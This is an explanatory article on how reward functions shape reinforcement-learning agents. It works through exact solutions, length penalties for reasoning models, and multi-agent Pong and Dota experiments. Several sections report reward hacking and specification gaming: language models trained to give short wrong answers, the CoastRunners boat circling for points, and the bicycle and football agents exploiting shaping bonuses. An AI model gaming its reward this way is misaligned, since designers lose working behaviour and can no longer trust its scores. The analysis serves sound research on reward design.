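# How reward design alone produces distinct agent behaviours in reinforcement learning

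## How a reward function turns into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, such as a video game, a simulated road or a list of maths problems with checkable answers. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward.

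A designer sets the agent's reward by writing a reward function. Most reward functions are sums of several reward terms, each of which adds a positive value (a bonus) or a negative value (a penalty) when a given event occurs, such as +1 for reaching a goal or −1 for a crash. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network.

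The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, while at γ = 0.9 it counts for about a third as much if it arrives ten steps later. Since actions often have uncertain results, the objective is the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

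An agent's behaviour is whatever turns out to earn the most reward, so changing the reward function may change the behaviour. The function itself contains no instructions about how to behave, and Sutton and Barto advise designers to use it to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". To show that the reward alone caused a difference in behaviour, an experimenter has to change only the reward function and keep the environment and learning algorithm the same. One common form of this test is an ablation, which removes one component, such as a reward term, and keeps the rest fixed. Chance can still mislead the experimenter, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that results in this field vary so much that valid conclusions are hard to draw. Problems small enough to solve exactly avoid this difficulty, because the experimenter can find the best policy without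 training an agent.

### Two routes and a step cost

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes. Route A takes 4 steps and ends at the goal (reward +1) with probability 0.9 or in a pit (reward −1) with probability 0.1. Route B takes 8 steps and always reaches the goal. The agent can also quit immediately for a reward of 0, or wander forever. The designer adds a small penalty c at every time step and does not discount rewards.

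Route A's ending is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, so the expected returns are:

- Route A: 0.8 − 4c
- Route B: 1 − 8c
- Quitting: 0

The two routes have the same expected return when 0.8 − 4c = 1 − 8c, which gives c = 0.05. Route A and quitting have the same expected return when 0.8 − 4c = 0, which gives c = 0.2. At each of these indifference points, the best behaviour switches from one option to the other.

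| Step cost | Route A | Route B | Quit | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0 | Wander forever |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0 | Safe route (B) |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Tie between A and B |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | Risky route (A) |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0 | Tie between A and quitting |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0 | Quit |

A negative step cost gives the agent a bonus for every step, so by never finishing it can collect more than any finite reward at the goal. When the step cost is above 0.2, the agent quits, because even on the route with the smaller total penalty, the penalty exceeds the reward at the end. Avoiding penalties by doing nothing is called an inaction trap.

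The switch in behaviour at a step penalty of 0.05 is the easiest to overlook. The reward has no term for risk, and a designer who raises the penalty from 0.04 to 0.06 probably just wants a faster agent. The agent does get faster, but it also falls into the pit one time in ten. The best available return only falls from 0.68 to 0.56, so a designer who watches only that number could miss the change.

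With no step penalty and no discounting, an agent earns the same return however long it takes to finish. Taking Route B immediately earns 1, and so does wandering for a thousand steps first. Sutton and Barto set a version of this as a puzzle, in which a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise, and shows no improvement at escaping.

Even without a step cost, discounting can make an agent hurry, and it can also make it reckless. With c = 0, Route A beats Route B whenever γ⁴ is less than 0.8, that is, when γ is below about 0.946, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would take the risky route. Discounting also limits how much an agent can earn by wandering endlessly. At γ = 0.99, a bonus has to exceed about 0.0101 per step before wandering beats the safe route. A fair comparison of two reward functions therefore needs the same discount factor for both.

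### Two published exact solutions

The same pattern appears in a standard teaching example with more choices than the two-route problem. The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* describes a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. An exit worth +1 is in the top right corner, an exit worth −1 is directly below it, and a wall fills one square in the middle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

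Because the agent can slip, the solution has to be a policy rather than a fixed list of moves. A policy prescribes a move for every square, including those the agent enters by accident. The five-move plan that would always reach the +1 exit if the agent never slipped has only about a 0.33 probability of reaching it when the agent can slip.

Russell and Norvig then vary the reward for each ordinary square and work out the best policy exactly:

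| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Head for +1 and take no risk of entering −1 |
| −0.04 | Mostly cautious, with some remaining risk |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk |
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

Six more policies are best in other ranges, which they leave as an exercise. As in the two-route problem, a positive reward for every step produces an agent that never finishes, a small penalty produces caution, and a larger one produces risk-taking. The grid has no option to quit, so the −1 exit serves as one when the penalty is largest.

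When the penalty per step is below 0.0221, the best policy is so cautious that an observer might conclude training had failed. In the square beside the −1 exit, the agent's best move is to push against the wall on the opposite side. It stays put with probability 0.8 and slips up or down to safety with probability 0.2, so it needs five attempts on average. The penalty for those extra steps is smaller than the expected loss from risking the −1 exit.

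*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describes an agent two squares to the right of the start, which can take a shortcut past the −1 exit or go the long way round. With a reward of −0.04 per step, the long way leads to an expected value of 0.6511 and the shortcut to 0.6323, so the agent chooses the long way by a margin of 0.019. By the time the step reward has fallen to −0.0850, the shortcut has the higher expected value.

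A penalty for one event can change a policy in the same way. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3.

Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem exactly for a range of rescue penalties. In their version, a search earns 1, waiting and recharging earn nothing, the discount factor is 0.9, and a search on a low battery ends in a rescue 40% of the time. On a low battery, recharging is the best action until the penalty falls to about 0.67, and below that searching is better. With these parameters, recharging has an expected return of about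 5.52 and searching once more before recharging has an expected return of about 5.79 minus 0.4 times the penalty, so the two are equal when the penalty is about 0.67.

A robot risks running out of battery when the penalty for doing so is 0.6, but not when it is 0.7. Raising the penalty further, to 3 or to 300, doesn't change the robot's behaviour, since recharging is already the best action. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Behaviour changes only when the penalty crosses an indifference point, where two actions are equally good, and a designer usually doesn't know where those points are.

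Farsang and Szegletes also varied the reward for waiting, this time with a rescue penalty of 3 and a much higher chance of draining the battery. With a waiting reward below about 0.55, the robot searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. Between 0.55 and 1, it searches until the battery runs low and then waits indefinitely, because waiting on a low battery now earns more reward than recharging to search again. Above 1, it never searches.

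### Which changes to the rewards matter

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, because every return is multiplied by that number too. If all rewards are ten times as large, the two routes return 8 − 40c and 10 − 80c, where c is the original step penalty, and the same route is better at each value of c as before. But if a designer multiplies only the goal and pit rewards by ten and leaves the step penalty at 0.1, this has the same effect on behaviour as cutting the penalty to 0.01, and the agent switches from the risky route to the safe one.

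Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. In a task that never ends, an extra k per step adds k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy from every state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Sutton and Barto give this as an exercise and follow it with one about tasks that end, such as a maze.

In the two-route problem, adding k to the reward for every step adds 4k to Route A, 8k to Route B and nothing to quitting, which is the same as lowering the step cost by k. With a step cost of 0.1, the agent takes the risky route. Adding 0.06 to every step makes it take the safe route, and adding 0.11 makes it never finish. A designer might add 0.11 merely to keep the rewards positive. The addition would be harmless here too if every episode had to last exactly the same number of steps. Some other added terms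 cannot change the best policy even when episodes vary in length, and potential-based shaping is the best-known example.

### Charging a language model for every token

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each token takes time and costs money. During reinforcement learning, each token is an action, so a penalty per token is a step penalty. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a reward for a verifiably correct answer combined with a penalty for length.

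In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 for each token. After 50 training steps, the mean answer length on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, had dropped from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%.

At that price a correct answer is worth 200 tokens, and the average reward per answer follows from the accuracy and the length:

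| Test set | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

On GSM8K the model became much worse at maths but collected more reward, so the training worked and the fault lay in the reward values. GSM-Hard, a harder variant, is the more extreme case. The original model's answers there averaged a reward of −0.33, so it would have scored higher by writing nothing. Those problems lie in the range where quitting is most advantageous. The average reward fell only on MultiArith, where the original model was nearly always right, and the drop was slight.

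The size of the loss may not be typical. Xie and colleagues ran this experiment as a baseline for their own method, using one small model and one penalty value.

The training method matters here as well. Xie and colleagues used group-relative training (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer i gets an advantage:

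Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Murphy explains that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed.

Suppose the same penalty of 0.005 per token applies to two hypothetical groups of four answers. Two answers in the first group are right, while all four in the second are wrong because the question is too hard.

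| Question | Tokens | Correct | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | Yes | 0.8 | +1.14 |
| First | 80 | Yes | 0.6 | +0.76 |
| First | 20 | No | −0.1 | −0.57 |
| First | 100 | No | −0.5 | −1.33 |
| Second | 20 | No | −0.1 | +1.52 |
| Second | 60 | No | −0.3 | +0.17 |
| Second | 80 | No | −0.4 | −0.51 |
| Second | 100 | No | −0.5 | −1.18 |

The first group works roughly as a designer would hope. In the second, a wrong answer of 20 tokens gets the strongest encouragement in the table. Without the length penalty, all four rewards in that group would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question, but with it the model learns to give short wrong answers. If many of the training questions are too hard for the model, this habit can spread to questions it could have solved.

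Part of the effect comes from dividing by σ. The rewards in the second group are close together, so σ is small and the division magnifies minor differences. Murphy describes this as a bias that affects very easy and very hard questions, and a variant of the method, Dr GRPO, leaves out the division. Without it, the short wrong answer would get +0.225, which is still positive but well below the +0.6 of the best correct answer.

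*HMPO* (2026) treats short wrong answers as reward hacking, which means collecting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. It multiplies the accuracy reward by the length reward, so that brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so the second group above again provides no training signal. Xie and colleagues similarly apply the per-token penalty in their own method only to correct answers.

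Another remedy is to adjust the length penalty during training. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters whose answers to competition maths problems averaged about 5,000 tokens. They too used GRPO, with groups of four. With a fixed penalty, length fell and accuracy held up for roughly 100 training steps, and then both dropped sharply. The adaptive penalty started at 0.001 per token, rose whenever training accuracy was above 62%, the model's approximate starting level, and fell whenever it was below. This cut length by more than half and reduced accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

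The length penalty started at 1 point per 1,000 tokens, so a correct answer of 5,000 tokens earned 1 − 5 = −4, and any over 1,000 tokens earned less than zero. The adaptive penalty had fallen to zero by about step 100 and stayed near it, while answers settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. Under the original penalty, even correct answers of that length would have earned negative rewards, and the pressure to shorten them would have continued. Much of the benefit seems to have come from removing the penalty in time.

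Penalising all reasoning equally also lowers accuracy on difficult problems, which need more reasoning. In the comparisons reported in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty on each reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on tests such as AIME, an American competition exam. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an alternative that estimates a question's difficulty from the model's success rate on it and applies a smaller penalty to hard questions.

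NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the accuracy losses in earlier work on length penalties to poor optimisation, and not to a need for better penalties. It uses the simplest length penalty, cutting answers off at a limit, and reduces output by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. Among other changes, it normalises rewards across a whole batch of questions, whereas GRPO normalises them within each question's group of answers. If *DLER* is right, the learning algorithm causes some of the accuracy loss that other experiments attribute to a length penalty, and a comparison that keeps the algorithm fixed shows the effect of a reward term only for that algorithm.

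## Pong players that compete or cooperate depending on one payment

When two agents learn in the same environment, the best behaviour for each depends on what the other does, and a designer can make their rewards agree or conflict. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) studies this in Pong, a video game where two players bat a ball across the screen with paddles that move up and down. A player scores a point by getting the ball past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins.

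A separate deep Q-network controlled each paddle. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates each action's Q-value, which is the return expected after taking that action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. Each network received only the screen image and its own reward, so the two could affect each other only through the game.

The player who lost the ball always received a reward of −1. Tampuu and colleagues set the scoring player's reward, ρ, to nine values from +1 to −1 and trained new agents for each. When ρ is +1, the game is ordinary competitive Pong. When ρ is −1, both players receive −1 whenever the ball goes out, so both do best by keeping it in play.

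Changing ρ actually alters two things, which becomes clear when each payment is split into two parts:

- Player who scores: (ρ − 1)/2 + (ρ + 1)/2
- Player who loses the ball: (ρ − 1)/2 − (ρ + 1)/2

The first part is a penalty that both players share, and the second is a prize that one player wins from the other. At ρ = 1, the shared penalty is 0 and the prize is 1. At ρ = −1, the shared penalty is −1 and there is no prize. At ρ = 0, the shared penalty is −1/2 and the prize is 1/2.

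### What happened as the payment fell

Each pair of agents trained for 12.5 million time steps and then played ten test games. Tampuu and colleagues measured how many times the paddles hit the ball before someone scored, how many times the ball bounced off the top and bottom walls per paddle hit, and how long the players took to serve. Angled shots off the walls are harder to return, so frequent wall bounces suggest competitive play. They measured serving time in frames, counting only those on which the agents choose an action.

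| Payment for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Serving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
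| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive pair exchanged about seven hits per point, many of them angled. The cooperative pair sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight back and forth, almost without end. The top edge helps because the agents still took occasional random actions, and these can move a paddle at the edge out of position in only one direction.

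In the table, rallies get shorter as ρ falls from 0.75 to 0, lengthen slightly down to −0.5, and then become 66 times as long at −0.75. These results don't support Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, a popular account by members of the same team, which describes the transition between these two styles as smooth.

The jump makes sense because, if every shot has the same chance of a miss, the average rally length is roughly one divided by that chance. A miss on one shot in seven gives rallies of about seven hits, and a miss on one in 650 gives rallies of about 650. Once both agents can hold the straight exchange, misses become rare and the average rises sharply. When they fail to reach it, the rally is about as short as before. This also explains why the spread at −0.75 and −1 is nearly as large as the average or larger.

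When ρ is between −1 and 0, the agents also have a reason to end the rally. At ρ = −0.5, keeping the ball in play forever is best for both, but if the rally is going to end anyway, an agent receives −0.5 for scoring and −1 for losing the ball. An agent that expects a miss soon therefore does better by attacking. At ρ = −0.75, the difference between the two penalties is only 0.25, so there is little to gain from attacking.

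The dip in the middle of the table is harder to explain. The prize for winning a point shrinks as ρ falls, which may weaken the training signal before the shared penalty is large enough to produce long rallies. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), a revised version of the study, rescaled the payments so that their absolute values had the same total at every ρ. Wall bounces then stayed high at positive values of ρ and tended to fall at negative ones, without the odd peak at 0.25. The original experiment had varied the strength of the training signal along with the incentive. Such rescaling doesn't affect the best policy, but it can change what a learning algorithm finds in a limited time.

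Each row of the table rests on only ten test games, which is few when the results vary this much, and the games seem to come from one trained pair per value of ρ. If so, the ± figures measure variation between games but not between training runs. The large difference between the ends of the table is much more reliable than the small differences in the middle.

### When serving pays

After a point, the player who scored has to press "fire" to put the ball back into play. At ρ = 0 or below, the agents learned not to press it, which is another case of the inaction trap. Every point can then bring only penalties or nothing, so leaving the ball out of play is the best choice.

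The game continued only because the agents sometimes acted at random. During the tests an agent did so 1% of the time, and "fire" was one of four possible actions, so an agent that never chose to serve would serve by accident about once in 400 frames. Most serving times in the lower half of the table are close to that figure. During most of training the rate of random actions was 5%, which gives one accidental serve every 80 frames. Without these serves, the cooperative agents could have avoided every penalty by never starting a rally, and they would have had no chance to learn the long exchanges.

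For positive values of ρ, a short calculation shows when an agent should serve. Let p be its chance of winning the next point, and ignore all later points. The expected reward from serving is:

pρ − (1 − p) = p(1 + ρ) − 1

Serving is therefore the better choice when p is greater than 1/(1 + ρ). That threshold is 0.5 at ρ = 1, 0.57 at ρ = 0.75, 0.67 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 0 it reaches 1, so serving is never the better choice. An accidental serve will eventually start the point, but discounting makes a later loss count for less, so the thresholds stay the same.

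Two equally good players each win half the points, so by this calculation they should refuse to serve at any ρ below 1. But at ρ = 0.75 the agents served after 129 frames on average, far sooner than they would have by accident alone.

One of two plausible reasons is that agents chose when to serve. Tampuu and colleagues point out in the 2017 version that serving can be worthwhile when the opponent is badly placed, even if it loses on average. Agents took longer to serve as the threshold rose, as we would expect if they were waiting for such moments.

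The agents also overestimated their returns. In competitive Pong one player's gain is the other's loss, so two equal players should each have an expected return of around zero. Tampuu and colleagues found that both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. Q-learning is prone to this error because it updates each estimate using the highest of several uncertain estimates for the next step, and the highest is often too high by chance. The predicted return also rose slightly as soon as an agent served, which made serving look worthwhile.

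Inflated estimates don't necessarily lead to bad choices, as the 2017 version notes. If the estimates for serving and waiting are too high by the same amount, the agent still picks the better one. The serving times don't show which of the two explanations is right, but the share of points won by the server could. If servers at ρ = 0.75 won less than 57% of the points they started, they were making a mistake that the reward function does not explain.

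Tampuu and colleagues suspected that more accurate estimates would produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ. They suggested Double Q-learning, a variant designed to reduce the overestimation, as a possible remedy. If their suspicion is right, where the jump in the table occurs depends partly on the algorithm, a deep Q-network from 2015 in its simplest two-player form.

### Paying for the ball's position

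A reward for scoring does not always produce competitive play. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, trained one deep Q-network at Pong and rewarded it according to where the ball was. In each of three zones (past the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and past the agent's own paddle) the reward was either 0 or 1, which gives eight reward functions. The results below are averages over eight checkpoints during training, each tested for 100,000 time steps.

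| Zones that pay | Points won | Points lost | Time steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past opponent | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| Between paddles | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| Between paddles and past opponent | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| All three | 6 | 1,321 | 76 |
| None | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| Random play, for comparison | 64 | 981 | 96 |

Adding a reward for getting the ball past the opponent doubled the points won but did not change the length of the rallies. The agent already earned 1 for every step the ball was in play, and a ball that passes the opponent soon goes out of play, so scoring added little to the agent's return. By contrast, long rallies in Tampuu and colleagues' experiment earned no reward and only delayed the one given at the end.

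Giving a reward in all three zones had almost the same result as giving it in none, because a constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Both agents lost nearly every point and did worse than random play, so someone who saw only the scores might think they had been trained to lose.

### Agents that meet new opponents

Tampuu and colleagues trained their agents together. Muszyński and Wang (2017), in *Happiness Pursuit*, trained Pong agents separately against a scripted opponent before matching them with each other. Two "selfish" agents, one for each side of the screen, received +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. Two "social" agents received a more complicated reward, which was highest for winning 11–10 while taking turns to score.

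| Match (left v. right) | Average score | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish v. selfish | 10.80–5.29 | 91%–9% |
| Social v. social | 3.50–10.93 | 3%–97% |
| Selfish v. social | 9.44–8.96 | 51%–49% |
| Social v. selfish | 8.92–9.05 | 40%–60% |

The most lopsided match was between the two agents whose reward favoured close games. Against the scripted opponent, the left-hand social agent had collected more of the social reward than the right-hand one (5.09 versus 4.41, out of a possible 10.5). It had learned to keep games close against that opponent, but the skill did not carry over to the match against the other social agent.

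The selfish agents' order also reversed, with the one that did better against the scripted opponent losing 91% of matches to the other. Muszyński and Wang suggest that the higher scorers had adapted too closely to their training opponent. That is plausible, but four agents are too few to show that doing well in training predicts doing badly afterwards. The social reward was also harder to learn, because the reward for a point depended on the score. It is safer to conclude that an agent's behaviour depends on both its reward function and the opponents it trained against.

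### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI adjusted the sharing of rewards during training in OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Dota 2 is a contest between two teams of five characters, called heroes, and a copy of the same neural network controlled each hero on OpenAI's team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called team spirit, written τ, which determines how much of each hero's reward goes to the team:

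rᵢ = (1 − τ)xᵢ + τx̄

xᵢ is the reward that hero i earned, x̄ is the average reward of the five heroes, and rᵢ is the reward used in training. Each hero keeps its own reward when τ = 0, and all five receive the same reward when τ = 1.

The setting changes which sacrifices are worthwhile. A hero's death costs it 1, and each unit of gold it collects earns it 0.006. Suppose a hero can die so that its teammates collect rewards totalling g. Ignoring what the enemy gains, the sacrifice raises that hero's own training reward if:

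g > 1 + 5(1 − τ)/τ

At τ = 0.3, the teammates have to gain more than 12.7, or about 2,100 gold. At τ = 0.8 the threshold is 2.25, or 375 gold, and at τ = 1 it is 1, or about 167 gold. With no team spirit, no gain to the teammates is large enough.

Berner and colleagues wanted heroes that played for the whole team, yet they started training at τ = 0.3. When rewards are shared, a hero's reward also depends on what its teammates do, so it is harder to learn which of its own actions helped. A low τ gives a clearer signal while the heroes are learning to fight. In the original run, τ later rose to 1. In a second run, called Rerun, τ rose from 0.3 to 0.8, and the system matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1.

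Berner and colleagues subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so whatever helped one team counted equally against the other.

Sharing rewards in this way would not make competitive Pong cooperative. The two players' rewards for a point are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so at τ = 1 both would always receive zero. The cooperative version works because it adds a penalty that both players can avoid.

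Some recent work with language models shares rewards fully from the start. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on a single collective reward, with no individual credit, and leaves them to learn their own roles. It cites earlier results on StarCraft in which agents trained only on the team's reward did as well as those trained with methods that estimate each agent's contribution, so the problem that led OpenAI to start with little sharing may not arise everywhere.

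### Language models with separate payoffs

Team spirit shares costs as well as benefits. If an agent instead shares the benefit of its work but bears the whole cost, it may leave worthwhile work undone. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measured where this happens by telling language models the payoffs in a game, without training them on those payoffs. An agent could keep a reward of 0.35, or give it up and incur a cost k to uncover a hidden danger for its partner. Uncovering the danger gave the pair a total benefit of 1, of which the agent received a share α.

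Helping is better for the agent when α − k > 0.35, so the indifference point is α = 0.35 + k. For the pair, helping is worthwhile whenever k is below 0.65, but with an equal share of 0.5, it benefits the agent only when k is below 0.15. Full team spirit would remove the gap between these two limits, because the agent would then bear only half of k and half of the lost reward.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to helping close to the predicted share at nine costs. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped just below the indifference point and always helped just above it. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 helped more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, although it correctly identified the option with the higher payoff every time it was asked. It sometimes wrote that helping would lower its payoff but that keeping the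 partner from an unsafe choice mattered more.

Training on individual payoffs can weaken cooperative habits of this kind. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on games where each player gains by being greedy but both lose if both are. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name and usual move labels removed so that the models would not recognise it. The models initially tended to cooperate. After group-relative training that rewarded each agent only for its own payoff, they earned the low payoffs that greedy play produces in all three games tested.

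Piche and colleagues define a version that gives each agent the sum of everyone's rewards, which makes the agents' interests identical. But an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit when it meets one with a different reward. They prefer Advantage Alignment, which keeps each agent's own payoff and changes the learning rule. It adds a term to the update that favours actions that help the other player when the agent's own recent results have been better than expected, and discourages them when those results have been worse. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with cooperative partners and retaliated against greedy ones, under the same payoffs that had made the other agents greedy.

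## Bonuses for progress that replace the goal

In Ubisoft's video game Roller Champions, two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A team must carry the ball past a series of checkpoints, in order, before it can shoot at the goal, and extra laps make the goal worth more points. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, describe agents that serve as opponents in practice matches and fill in for players who disconnect.

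Every agent on a team received a reward of 2 for each point the team scored. Agents that act at random rarely complete the whole sequence, so the team also received a small reward at each checkpoint, equal to 0.05 times the checkpoint's number. Researchers call such added rewards shaping because they guide learning but are not the goal. With shaping, the agents learned to score.

Iskander and colleagues also wanted the agents to skate on the arena's walls, so they added a bonus for the player holding the ball. The bonus grew with the player's height on the wall, up to 0.003. The agents learned to collect it and stopped playing the game.

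If the agent receives a bonus of 0.003 at every step, about 667 steps at the top of the wall add up to the reward of 2 for a point, before discounting, and about 17 steps add up to the reward for the first checkpoint. Training episodes ended at the first goal, so scoring also stopped the bonus.

Discounting favours the wall when the goal is far away. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the top of the wall forever is worth 0.003/(1 − 0.99) = 0.3. A single point more than about 189 steps away is worth less than that.

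A bonus for passing the ball failed in the same way. Agents trained without either bonus still consistently learned both behaviours. They skated on the walls to avoid opponents, and after about 30 million training steps they were coordinating their passes. One agent often carried the ball past two checkpoints and passed to a teammate waiting at the third. Agents already had a reason to skate on the walls when it helped their team score, so the wall-skating bonus mainly encouraged them to do it at other times.

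Another reward setting changed the agents' style without stopping them from playing. Iskander and colleagues varied the penalty a team received whenever its opponent earned a reward. When the penalty equalled the reward, the agents defended cautiously and never tried for multi-point goals. When it was half the reward, they combined attack and defence. With no penalty, they quickly learned to score multi-point goals but took longer to learn to defend well.

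The penalties had caused an inaction trap in an earlier version. The trap disappeared after the developers blocked actions the agent couldn't perform at the time, such as throwing a ball it didn't have. The trap therefore depended on the available actions as well as the penalties.

### A bicycle, a football and a boat

In the late 1990s, two physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the first task, staying upright. The only reward term was a penalty for falling over, and after about 500 falls on average, an agent could balance for 1,000 seconds. The agent could not avoid the penalty by doing nothing, because the bicycle would then fall over.

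In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards as it approached the goal and then riding away without penalty. The stability of a bicycle in a circle of the right size also contributed to this behaviour.

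*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar problem with a football-playing robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Because possession matters in football, they gave the robot a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

The best-known example is an agent steering a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

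Unlike the bicycle's designers, OpenAI's researchers added no bonus to the boat race, although DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. They trained the agent on the game's own score, which comes from hitting targets and includes no direct reward for progress around the course, and assumed that a high score would require finishing the race. The bicycle's designers could have fixed their reward by penalizing movement away from the goal, whereas the boat's reward also needed a term for finishing.

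### Why circling pays

A loop of three states can reproduce the bicycle's behaviour. Suppose an agent starts at Far and can move to Middle and then to Near. From Near it can either go back to Far or step to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each of the two steps towards Near.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced, replaces this bonus with a difference between scores. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward:

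F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 0 at Far, 0.1 at Middle, 0.2 at Near and 0 at the goal. The two methods then give these extra rewards:

| Step or policy | Progress bonus | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|
| Far to Middle | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Middle to Near | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| Near to Far | 0 | −0.2 |
| Near to goal | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total return from circling forever | 6.70 | 0 |
| Total return from going straight to the goal | 1.18 | 0.98 |

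With the progress bonus, circling earns more than five times as much as finishing. Reducing the bonus makes finishing the better option only if the bonus falls below about 0.015 per step, where the two earn the same for this loop and discount factor.

With the potential difference, the penalty for returning to Far cancels the bonuses for approaching the goal, so a lap earns exactly zero reward. The penalty of 0.2 for entering the goal takes back the bonuses the agent received on the way, so going straight there returns 0.98, the same as without shaping.

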